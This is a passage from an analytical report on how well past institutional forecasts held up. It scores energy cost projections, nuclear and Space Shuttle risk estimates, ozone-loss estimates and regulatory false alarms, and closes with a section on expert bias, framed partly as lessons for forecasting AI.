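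The physical and information statements differ more consistently in what they require. Many of the physical ones require something to become much lighter, smaller or more powerful than in the 1990s, while most of the information ones only require a system to perform a function. This difference comes partly from wording and partly from the physical difficulty itself, and nobody has separated the two. Researchers could try by asking people who don't know the outcomes to rate how demanding each statement was, then comparing only statements with similar ratings.

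*STAR 21* seems to contradict the pattern. Its section on computers, AI and robotics got a C, while those on materials and biotechnology got Bs. This is probably because its reviewers counted developments it had failed to predict, and the most serious of these were in computing and communication. The other two studies counted only what forecasters had written down. In a field that improves quickly, most of what experts predict eventually happens, but so do important developments that none of them mentioned. A high hit rate for forecasts about computing is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters will predict the next big change. Many of the forecasts that underestimated the pace of AI progress came from people who knew the field well.

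## Numerical projections of cost and deployment

Forecasts of energy costs and capacity are the easiest institutional claims to score because their meaning is clear. Over the past two decades, energy forecasters have mostly underestimated the amount of solar and wind power and overestimated its price.

### Where the numbers come from

An energy agency usually gets its figures from a computer model of the whole energy system. According to its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) feeds its model oil prices, economic growth and current law, and the model calculates how much energy Americans will produce and use, and what they will pay for it. The main result is called the Reference case, and other cases change an assumption, for example by making oil and gas more plentiful. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular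 energy technologies in European countries* points out that many energy models calculate the best system for given costs and policies, which may not be the one people build.

In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for a range of future costs with probabilities. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) describes a survey of 140 wind specialists. Respondents estimated a typical cost, a low cost with a 10% chance that the true figure would be lower, and a high cost with a 10% chance that it would be higher.

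A trend model extends a curve through past data. In its general form, Moore's law has costs fall by a fixed percentage every year. Theodore Wright suggested in 1936 that costs depend on experience instead, and fall by a fixed share each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. This is the experience curve, or Wright's law:

**New cost = old cost × (new cumulative production ÷ old cumulative production)^(−b)**

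The share saved with each doubling is 1 − 2^(−b). *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* gives 28% for batteries, so b is about 0.47. At that rate, a battery pack that costs $100 per kilowatt-hour today would cost $72 after one doubling, $52 after two and $27 after four.

To put a date on those prices, a forecaster also has to predict production. Battery production has grown by about 60% a year, and *Using learning curves* combines the two trends to get a price of $27 in 2050. But at 60% a year, four doublings take only six years. At that rate, production would double more than 17 times from 2024 to 2050, and a pack would cost about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would hardly cover the cost of materials. The price in 2050 therefore depends mostly on when growth slows, which the experience curve does not predict.

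Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means fitting each law to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts for later years with what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two give the same forecast when production grows at a steady rate. If production grows by 60% a year, for example, a 28% fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production is the same as a 20% fall each year. That makes it hard to tell which law is right. A government deciding whether to subsidise production needs to know, because a subsidy would make the technology cheaper sooner under Wright's law but have no effect on its cost under Moore's law.

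Researchers at Oxford have since used these curves to produce probability ranges instead of single figures (reviewed in Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress*). Way and colleagues (2022) used the curves in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts* to estimate that a rapid switch to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. A government that relied on higher cost forecasts could reach the opposite conclusion.

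### Experts against trend models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) scored past expert elicitations and four trend models against actual costs in 2019. The models, based on either Wright's law or Moore's law, forecast the same costs from earlier starting years. The six technologies were nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser, a device that uses electricity to make hydrogen (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*). The longest horizon was ten years.

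Each forecast was a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so a well-calibrated method's ranges would contain the actual cost nine times in ten. The trend models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But both methods' medians were too high for five of the six. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is that policy, markets and public attitudes changed across the whole energy sector.

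The experts' ranges were too narrow, and Meng and colleagues found that experts also generally gave narrower ranges than the models for 2030. A wide range is more likely to contain the actual cost, so part of the models' advantage comes from the width of their ranges. That advantage is real if past errors were large enough to justify such wide ranges, but the models still did not predict how fast costs would fall.

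The comparison also slightly favoured the models, because the researchers ran them afterwards and could choose which ones to include, while the experts made their forecasts at the time. Still, both laws are decades old, so nobody designed them to fit the costs of 2019. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, includes the researchers' warning that six technologies are too few to show that models are generally better. The six also provide fewer than six independent tests, because a change in climate policy can make wind, solar and electrolysers cheaper at the same time.

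Actual costs in 2030 will allow a stronger test of the models and the experts. For that year, the model forecasts are lower than the expert forecasts for modular technologies, which are mass-produced as small units, and higher for less modular ones.

In 2015, Berkeley Lab and its partners surveyed specialists about the future cost of wind power. By 2019–20, both onshore and offshore wind were cheaper than the specialists' low estimates. Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, and onshore and offshore costs tend to move together, so the miss alone doesn't prove that the specialists were overconfident. But nearly all other forecasts from around 2015 were wrong too. In a similar survey five years later, specialists predicted future costs about half as high as those predicted in 2015.

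### What the agencies' own reviews found

EIA regularly compares its old projections with what happened. The table uses EIA's figures for electricity from natural gas and gives the error in each annual edition's projection for 2021. A minus sign means the projection was too low.

| Edition | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error for 2021 | −29.1% | −26.1% | −23.7% | −12.4% | −0.7% | +4.0% | −9.3% | −0.7% |

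A 29% error over six years is large for a mature technology in a country with excellent statistics. Most later editions were closer, but the 2021 edition was less accurate than the two before it.

The 2026 review, which covers other fuels, found that EIA's Reference cases underestimated oil, gas, wind and solar production and overestimated coal production and total energy use. Projections of nuclear output and electricity prices were fairly close, the latter partly because errors cancelled out. Gas and renewables turned out cheaper than expected, which offset higher spending on equipment and regulatory compliance. Checking only the electricity price would have missed these errors.

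Percentage errors can also mislead. EIA notes that its average percentage error for net gas imports rose sharply as imports approached zero, because even a small absolute error is a large percentage of a number close to zero. The 2026 review replaces the older tables of percentage errors with charts of several cases. The charts make it easier to see whether the outcome fell within the range of cases, but readers who want an overall error figure have to calculate it from EIA's data file.

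### "Not a prediction"

EIA has long argued that its projections should not be read as predictions. Its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, which covers editions from 1982 to 2008, calls the projections statements "of what might happen" under given assumptions. One assumption is that laws stay as they are, so tax credits expire on schedule. Congress repeatedly extended the credits for wind and solar power, and EIA says this led it to underestimate both.

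This defence of the solar and wind projections as conditional forecasts is fair, because the condition was not met. Assuming current law is also useful, because it lets Congress see what will happen if it does nothing. But once Congress had extended a tax credit several times, expiry on schedule was no longer the most likely outcome. A company deciding whether to build a gas plant needs to know the most likely outcome, and the Reference case was a poor guide to it.

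The defence also doesn't explain all the errors. EIA attributes much of the unexpected growth in oil and gas production to better drilling in shale rock, which didn't require a change in the law. In some years, gas production exceeded even the projection in which EIA had assumed more plentiful resources and faster technical progress.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) gives critics of its record on solar power a similar answer. It presents its scenario based on governments' stated policies as showing where those policies would lead, not as a prediction of what governments will do. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, notes that the IEA assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios. Its "normative" scenarios start from a goal, such as a limit on warming, and work out what reaching it would require. *Hits and misses*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank,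 finds large gaps between these normative scenarios and reality for both solar and nuclear power. The world has built less nuclear power than every normative scenario since 2010 called for.

When results fall short of a normative scenario, that isn't a forecasting error, since countries may not have pursued the goal. Repeatedly underestimating solar is harder to excuse, because governments and investors use the scenarios to judge which technologies are worth backing.

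The IEA's battery price forecasts were also far too high. *Using learning curves* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric lorries, which put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, in line with the IEA's predictions. Prices reached that level in 2024. Policies stronger than the forecasters assumed may explain part of the 26-year gap, but probably not all of it.

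### Forecasting when growth will slow

New technologies often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve:

**Growth rate = initial growth rate × (1 − current level ÷ ceiling)**

Suppose a technology starts out growing by 30% a year and has reached 5% of its ceiling. It should now be growing by 28.5%. If a bad year cuts that to 25%, a forecaster who trusts the formula will put the ceiling at six times the current level, when it is actually twenty times. A good year would make the forecast ceiling too high, and growth of 30% or more would suggest that there is no ceiling.

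Wagenvoort argues that these errors tend to run in one direction. In simulations where the true ceiling was known, standard fitting methods tended to put it too low, and the bias could persist even after 30% of the growth had occurred. The estimates also varied widely. To correct the bias, Wagenvoort generates artificial histories from the fitted curve and fits a new curve to each. He then measures how far the new ceilings fall below that of the original curve and adjusts the original estimate accordingly. With this correction, the data for solar power and electric vehicles point to continued growth.

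Wagenvoort also collected 120 histories of technologies and other innovations, from medieval monasteries to mobile phones. The logistic curve assumes symmetrical growth, but growth in these histories was typically asymmetrical, and an asymmetrical curve gave better forecasts. For solar power, the method gives a median forecast of about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, which is higher than in nearly all the scenarios in the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. For wind, the median is about 5,000 terawatt-hours, lower than in many of those scenarios, so the method does not produce high forecasts for all renewables.

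The 90% range for solar power runs from 13,000 to 470,000 terawatt-hours. World electricity demand was 27,500 in 2023, so the range runs from under half of that to 17 times as much. A range this wide will probably contain the actual figure, but it's of little help to someone deciding how many power lines to build. Wagenvoort reports that the method's ranges were well calibrated on the historical data. However, the data include only technologies with a complete S-curve, so they leave out those that never took off.

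Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, reaches a compatible conclusion by a different method. Several recent models had forecast limits to the growth of solar and onshore wind power, but Baumgärtner found many of those results unreliable. Neither technology's growth had clearly stopped being exponential, and the data did not reliably show when it would. Baumgartner, Way and colleagues, in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, attribute such results to selective use of data and overfitting, which means fitting a curve to random variation. The economist J. Doyne Farmer worked with both doctoral researchers and on the 2013 test of experience curves, so these studies are not entirely independent.

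A projection can depend more on the choice of growth curve than on the data. Baumgärtner calculates that at the current yearly rate of construction, renewables would replace fossil fuels in electricity generation in 2064. If solar power instead keeps growing exponentially, it could supply the required amount on its own by 2035.

### Where trend models fail

A trend model does badly when the trend changes. Berkeley Lab estimates that the cost of onshore wind power recently fell by 35% to 46% per doubling, two to four times the long-term rate. A forecaster who had extended the long-term curve would have been too pessimistic, like the experts. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds a similar change in the cost of launching cargo into space, which around 2010 began to fall faster with each doubling. Nobody could have read the new rate from the earlier data, and the same risk applies to trends in the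 length of tasks that AI can complete.

Trends can also slow down. Baumgärtner expects solar costs to keep falling but thinks wind costs may soon reach a floor. Materials set a minimum price, and some parts of a project may not get cheaper with experience.

Even with a reliable learning rate, forecasters have to decide which technologies' production to count. *The structure of technological learning* shows that reasonable choices lead to very different cost projections for electrolysers. In a hypothetical example, factories have made 1 gigawatt of a new type of electrolyser and 9 gigawatts of an older one, and costs fall by 20% each time cumulative production doubles. If only the new type's own production lowers its cost, making another gigawatt of it cuts that cost by 20%. If production of either type lowers the cost of both, the same gigawatt adds only a tenth to their combined production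 and cuts the cost by 3%.

A trend model needs past data. For an emerging technology there may be no data on cost or production, and CMCC notes that experts are then often the only source. Meng and colleagues could compare expert forecasts with trend models only for technologies that already had a record, so their results don't show how well experts forecast the newest ones.

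## Estimates of environmental harm and accident risk

Public bodies also have to estimate dangers that have not yet caused harm. With no trend to extend, they work out from theory how the harm could happen and how large or likely it would be. AI risk bodies do the same when they assess catastrophic accidents. In the older cases, experts often identified the source of a danger correctly but misjudged its size, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

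### Four estimates of ozone loss

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the layer, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. They predicted an ozone loss of 7% to 13% over the next hundred years, according to *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptic's article in the magazine *Reason*.

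Panels of the US National Academy of Sciences then published four estimates of the eventual loss of ozone if the world kept using CFCs. The first two figures below come from *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980), and the others from the Academy's later reports.

| Year of report | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5%, half of it within 30 years |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% |
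| 1984 | 2% to 4% |

The estimates swung because chemists kept correcting the reaction speeds in their models. Most chlorine in the ozone layer is held in a harmless compound until hydroxyl, a short-lived fragment of water, releases it. In 1977 a laboratory measurement showed that one reaction produces hydroxyl much faster than chemists had assumed, so the estimates of ozone loss rose. A few years later, other measurements showed that hydroxyl also disappears faster than assumed, and the estimates fell again. By 1984 the Academy thought that total ozone might increase, as Reason points out, because other gases would offset the effect of CFCs.

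These swings mattered for policy. The Academy estimated in 1982 that each 1% of ozone lost would cause another 12,000 to 30,000 cases of skin cancer, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). At that rate, the 1979 forecast implied roughly 200,000 to 500,000 extra cases, while a 3% loss, the middle of the 1984 range, implied 36,000 to 90,000. Jacobs mentions a British government report that called the significance of such estimates doubtful, and the report was right to doubt their size.

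In May 1985 British scientists reported that about 40% of the ozone over Antarctica had disappeared in the southern spring of 1984. They had first suspected a faulty instrument and delayed publication. Satellite readings then confirmed a hole the size of the continental United States. The models had left out its cause because they covered only reactions between gases. In the polar winter, chlorine compounds react on the surface of cloud particles and turn into forms that destroy ozone quickly once the sun returns.

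The hole didn't contradict any of the four estimates, which were about the eventual world average. It covered about 1.6% of the Earth's surface, so losing 40% of the ozone above that area lowered the world average by only about 0.6%. The panels had forecast a slow, global decline and missed a sudden, regional one, but checking only their percentages would not have revealed the miss.

The panels were right that CFCs were a threat to the ozone layer that deserved attention, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Their percentage estimates can no longer be tested, because they assumed continued use of CFCs and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production. But an official who always trusted the latest estimate would have been least worried in 1984, just before the ozone hole became public.

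### How the Reactor Safety Study built its number

In 1957 a US government laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts, who put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million for each year a reactor runs. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

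Fifteen years later the Commission set out to calculate one. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also called WASH-1400. The study covered the two types of large water-cooled reactor then in use in the United States. These reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melting, so Rasmussen's team had to estimate the probability of a melt from data on smaller failures.

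The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could cause it.

In an invented example, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000, and this path will lead to a melt once in ten million reactor-years. Rasmussen's team examined thousands of such paths and added up the probabilities. The total was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or a one-in-200 chance each year of a melt somewhere among the 100 reactors they expected the country to have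 by about 1980.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that few core melts would kill anyone. It put the chance of an accident at one of the 100 reactors killing a thousand or more people at one in a million per year, the same as for a meteorite hitting an American city. The researchers admitted that they couldn't prove they had considered every accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

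Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. A flood or a mistake by the same mechanic can stop both pumps, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If one in ten of each pump's failures is of this kind, both pumps will fail about once in 925 attempts instead of once in 10,000, which makes a melt by this path almost eleven times as likely.

### What the Lewis review criticised

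Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. The NRC then appointed seven reviewers, including both critics and defenders of the study, under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were sure that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated" the margins of error.

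Lewis and colleagues found some errors that understated the risk and others that overstated it. Rasmussen's team had probably given too little weight to common-cause failures, and the reviewers were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team believed. But the team also did not account for operators improvising in an emergency, as they had done at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama after a fire in 1975. The reviewers also found that the team had too little data and had used some wrong statistical methods, and that its calculations were too hard to follow for outside experts to check them properly.

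The summary, which far more people read, did not make the uncertainty clear. The regulator's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (NRC, 2011), acknowledges that the team presented its low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty".

The nuclear industry disagreed about the number. A reply from the Electric Power Research Institute, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study had probably overstated the risk and, at worst, had understated it by a factor of less than four. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the estimate with the experience of American, foreign and naval reactors and concluded that it could not be too low. The institute's members were electricity companies, so it had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

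Lewis and colleagues praised the study's method and thought its ranking of dangers was more useful than its totals. Rasmussen's team had found that much of the risk came from small leaks, human error and "transients", which are disturbances that force a reactor to shut down. Until then, safety work had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. In September 1978 the reviewers complained that the NRC had not adjusted its research and rules to reflect these findings.

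Six months later, a transient at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to a partial core melt. A valve stuck open and let cooling water leak out, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had identified all these dangers, so its claims about which risks deserved attention held up very well, whether or not its probability estimate was accurate.

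### Core melts since 1975

A Poisson model gives the chance of seeing a certain number of accidents if they happen independently and at a constant rate:

**Chance of exactly k accidents = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!**

Here λ, the expected number, is the yearly rate multiplied by the reactor-years. The table tests the study's rate of one in 20,000. The American reactor-years are rough estimates.

| Reactors counted | Reactor-years | Accidents expected | Accidents that damaged a core | Chance of at least that many |
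|---|---|---|---|---|
| American water-cooled, up to Three Mile Island | 400 | 0.02 | 1 | 2% |
| American water-cooled, up to 2026 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
| All power reactors in the world, up to about 2014 | 15,000 | 0.75 | 8 | 1 in 800,000 |
| The same, if only four of the eight count | 15,000 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.7% |

The first row makes the study look inaccurate, but the test is biased because it stops counting at the moment of an accident. The second row is the fairest test of what Rasmussen's team estimated, but it is too weak to show whether the estimate was right. One accident in 5,000 reactor-years would be unsurprising whether the true rate was one in 20,000 or one in 2,000.

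The worldwide record is very hard to reconcile with the *Reactor Safety Study*'s rate of one core-damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years. Worldwide, such accidents occurred about once in 1,900 reactor-years, roughly eleven times that rate. Rasmussen's team said in the study's summary that its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five, but even at five times the study's rate, the chance of eight or more accidents would be only about 4%. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju 2014) compared the record with the industry's probability estimates in general and concluded that the record rules them out with very high confidence, even if safety standards have varied.

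But the study's defenders can fairly object that it did not cover reactors worldwide. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design unlike either American design in the study. Rasmussen's team also warned against applying its rate to reactors in 2000, which it expected to be safer. The objection is weaker for Fukushima, where a tsunami in 2011 led to core melts in three boiling-water reactors of American design. Japan was outside the study's scope, but the accident was a common-cause failure of the kind that worried Lewis and colleagues.

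The model also has weaknesses. Meltdowns at three reactors caused by one tsunami are not independent events, and *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2021) questions the assumptions regulators must make to express the risk as a constant rate. The count also depends on what qualifies as an accident. No authoritative public list exists, so *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) reconstructed one from the literature. For a randomly chosen five-year period, it estimates a 14% chance of an accident at level 7, the top of the international scale, and a 67% chance of one at level 4 or above.

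The NRC still relies on the method. NRC staff members Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) examined whether accidents such as Fukushima had made the method unnecessary, and they call it "an important decision-support tool".

### The Space Shuttle

NASA's engineers and managers differed by a factor of a thousand in their estimates of the risk of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. He noted that by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

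The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, or about one in 68 flights. The chance of at least two losses was 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate. Feynman collected the engineers' views after Challenger, so they had some benefit of hindsight, but their figure also fits the 110 flights after that accident, which included one loss.

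Past launches already supported a figure like the engineers'. NASA's range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. They argued that the chance of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0", which sounds more like a goal than an estimate.

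Managers also treated each safe return as evidence that the Shuttle was safe. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights before Challenger, though the designers had expected no erosion. Officials reasoned that because the seals had held before, they would hold again. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot does not make the next one safer. The near-failures were better evidence about the risk than the number of Shuttles lost, which was still zero.

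### The rule of three

A long run without accidents only limits how high the risk can be. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives a simple upper limit, known as the rule of three:

**If an event has not happened in n trials, its probability is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence**

When the *Reactor Safety Study* came out, 200 reactor-years without a core melt showed only that the rate was probably below 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The study estimated a rate of 1 in 20,000, which is 300 times lower, so experience could neither support nor contradict it. Confirming a rate below 1 in 20,000 this way would take 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or 150 years with 400 reactors running. The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of Lewis's seven reviewers, doubted that the study's method of calculation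 could show with high confidence that a melt was much less likely than experience had already established.

Some estimates of the Shuttle's risk remain untested even though its flight record is complete. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail. NASA's managers gave 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. The Shuttle flew 135 times, and the engines caused neither of its two losses. If the estimates refer to losing the Shuttle, this record implies a risk below about 1 in 45, which is consistent with all four estimates, even though the highest is at least a thousand times the lowest.

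A few accidents can quickly discredit a very low risk estimate, but it is hardly ever possible to confirm one. Two losses discredited the managers' figure for the whole Shuttle, while no realistic number of safe flights could have confirmed it. The estimates for individual parts that go into the calculation are easier to check, because pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures.

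### How common false alarms are

Critics of regulation often claim that officials overreact to unproven dangers. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim on 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in a 2013 European Environment Agency volume. They found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts, and most came from a few critics' books. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence had shown with high confidence that the risk did not exist.

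Only four cases qualified. The counts below come from the full list in their chapter.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action on one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
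| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food, and a maize disease that the US government expected to return in force in 1971. The 88 also include the destruction of the ozone layer, because a 1994 book had dismissed it, but Hansen and Tickner classed it as a real risk.

They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses, but their figures can't show this. The 88 cases are complaints about warnings, so four in 88 is the share of complaints they accepted. Measuring how often warnings are false would require a list of all warnings. The agency's examples of misses came from a separate volume, whose editors chose them because early warnings had gone unheeded.

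Hansen and Tickner also classified the cases themselves, and acknowledge that other researchers might have sorted them differently. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected to an earlier version of the work, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He argued that its criteria labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating disputed statistical links as proven causes. With such criteria, researchers would find few false alarms even if there were many.

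The size of the uncertain group supports Cox's concern. If all 32 uncertain risks turned out not to exist, false alarms would rise from four to 36, or 41% of the list. That is unlikely, but four is close to the lowest count consistent with the evidence.

The definition suits regulators better than bodies that only give advice. The claim that a common vaccine causes autism was wrong, and it frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children. It doesn't count as a false alarm under this definition because no government restricted the vaccine. An advisory body that had made the same claim would have raised a false alarm by ordinary standards, so some of the 11 unregulated cases should count when scoring advisory bodies.

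The American response to swine flu in 1976 shows the harm a false alarm can do. In January twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. The outbreak fitted three popular theories about when pandemics occur. President Gerald Ford's scientific advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million Americans were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. The government spent over $100 million on the programme and paid $83 million in compensation.

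Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was clearly wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people a pandemic could have killed. They are more critical of how the government reached it. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

It can be hard to tell a warning that was wrong from one that worked. Nitrites, which preserve cured meat, can form compounds that cause cancer, and in the late 1970s the United States debated whether to ban them. The government instead required producers to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Within a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the compounds. Two critics later called the affair one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times".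 We can't tell from the safety of today's bacon whether they are right, because producers changed the recipe.

The *Reactor Safety Study*'s risk estimate for one of its two reactor types also became partly out of date because engineers acted on its findings. Rasmussen's team had found that faulty check valves, which are meant to let water flow only one way, were the main contributor to the risk of a meltdown in those reactors. By 1978 the plants concerned had dealt with the problem, according to Lewis and colleagues.

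Comparing places that acted on a warning with places that didn't can sometimes show whether the warning was false or the response prevented the harm. Only about a fifth of Americans had the swine flu vaccine, and the virus did not reappear anywhere that winter, even in countries that vaccinated nobody. Vaccination therefore can't explain why the epidemic never came, and the warning was a false alarm.

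No such comparison is possible for the ozone layer, because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere and affect every country. Researchers have to simulate what would have happened if the warnings had been ignored. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues modelled CFC production that kept growing by 3% a year. In their simulation, two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, far more than any of the Academy's panels had forecast. The panels had mostly assumed constant emissions, however, so the figures are not directly comparable. Newman's result also comes from a model, as the original warnings did, although his team could check their model against two decades of measurements of the ozone hole.

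## Biases of experts, panels and the institutions that employ them

Many errors in these records recur in a way that random mistakes would not. The Army's panels overestimated most of the technologies they picked, energy agencies underestimated solar power for years, and NASA's managers thought the Shuttle was a thousand times safer than its engineers did. Some of the causes lie with the experts, some with how panels combine their answers, and some with the institutions that pay for the work.

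### Experts on their own field

The more expert people consider themselves in a technology, the more optimistic about it they tend to be. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) found this pattern in two national Delphi surveys, Germany's of 1993 and Austria's of 1998. Among those who rated themselves top experts, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or government. AI panels that include company staff may have the same bias. Tichy attributes the over-optimism to experts' involvement in the work and their tendency to underrate the problems of getting a technology built and adopted. The bias was stronger for organisational innovations, which often meet resistance from other people, and for the least pioneering innovations.

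Five years earlier, *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology* (Kondo and Hiromatsu, 1997) had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that using only experts would make the results more reliable. It examined Japan's 1992 survey, whose respondents included both specialists and people with less expertise. Germany's 1993 survey copied Japan's, so the two studies used some of the same questions.

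Neither study can have relied mainly on outcomes, because hardly any of the dates in the 1992 survey had passed by 1997, and many of those in the German and Austrian surveys were still in the future in 2002. Tichy's top experts were more optimistic than other respondents, but the others may have been too pessimistic.

The two conclusions are compatible if experts agree with each other more closely than outsiders do but share a bias. Provided that respondents' other errors are independent, the typical error of a panel's average is:

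**Typical error = √(shared bias² + individual spread² ÷ number of people)**

Suppose top experts' forecasts of a date are four years too early on average, with a spread of five years between individuals, while a mixed group's are only one year too early on average but have a spread of ten years. With four people on each panel, the experts' average will typically be wrong by 4.7 years and the mixed group's by 5.1. With a hundred people on each, the errors fall to 4.0 and 1.4 years. Adding people reduces the scatter but not the shared bias, so variety matters more than expertise in large panels, and expertise matters more in small ones.

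How far to trust specialists also depends on the kind of claim. Whether a new battery chemistry can work is a feasibility claim, which few people outside the field can usefully judge. When drivers will buy the battery is an adoption claim that also depends on prices, regulators and habits, and Tichy's explanation suggests that insiders will be too hopeful about these. Fye and colleagues similarly found that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when. But specialists can misjudge feasibility too. Japan's reviewers blamed technical difficulty for most failed topics in medicine, and specialists should have had an advantage in judging that difficulty.

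Experts also rate their own field as more important than outsiders do, and may be overrating it. For NISTEP's *The 8th Science and Technology Foresight Survey Summary* (2005), about 2,000 specialists scored research areas inside and outside their own field, giving up to ten points for each area's effects on knowledge, the economy and society. Wherever insiders and outsiders differed by two points or more, the insiders had given the higher score. Most of these gaps were in space, ocean and earth science and in business management. The two groups hardly differed on how Japanese research compared with foreign research, so insiders didn't rate their own field higher on every measure.

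NISTEP then adjusted the final scores to account for the outsiders' views. Of the 64 areas with the largest overall effects, 54 stayed on the list, so the bias had little effect on most of it. But the number from space, ocean and earth science fell by half. Planetary exploration and deep-sea observation dropped out, while global warming and traffic safety came in. Space and ocean researchers depend heavily on public money and so had a lot to gain from a high score, though they may also have known of benefits that outsiders didn't.

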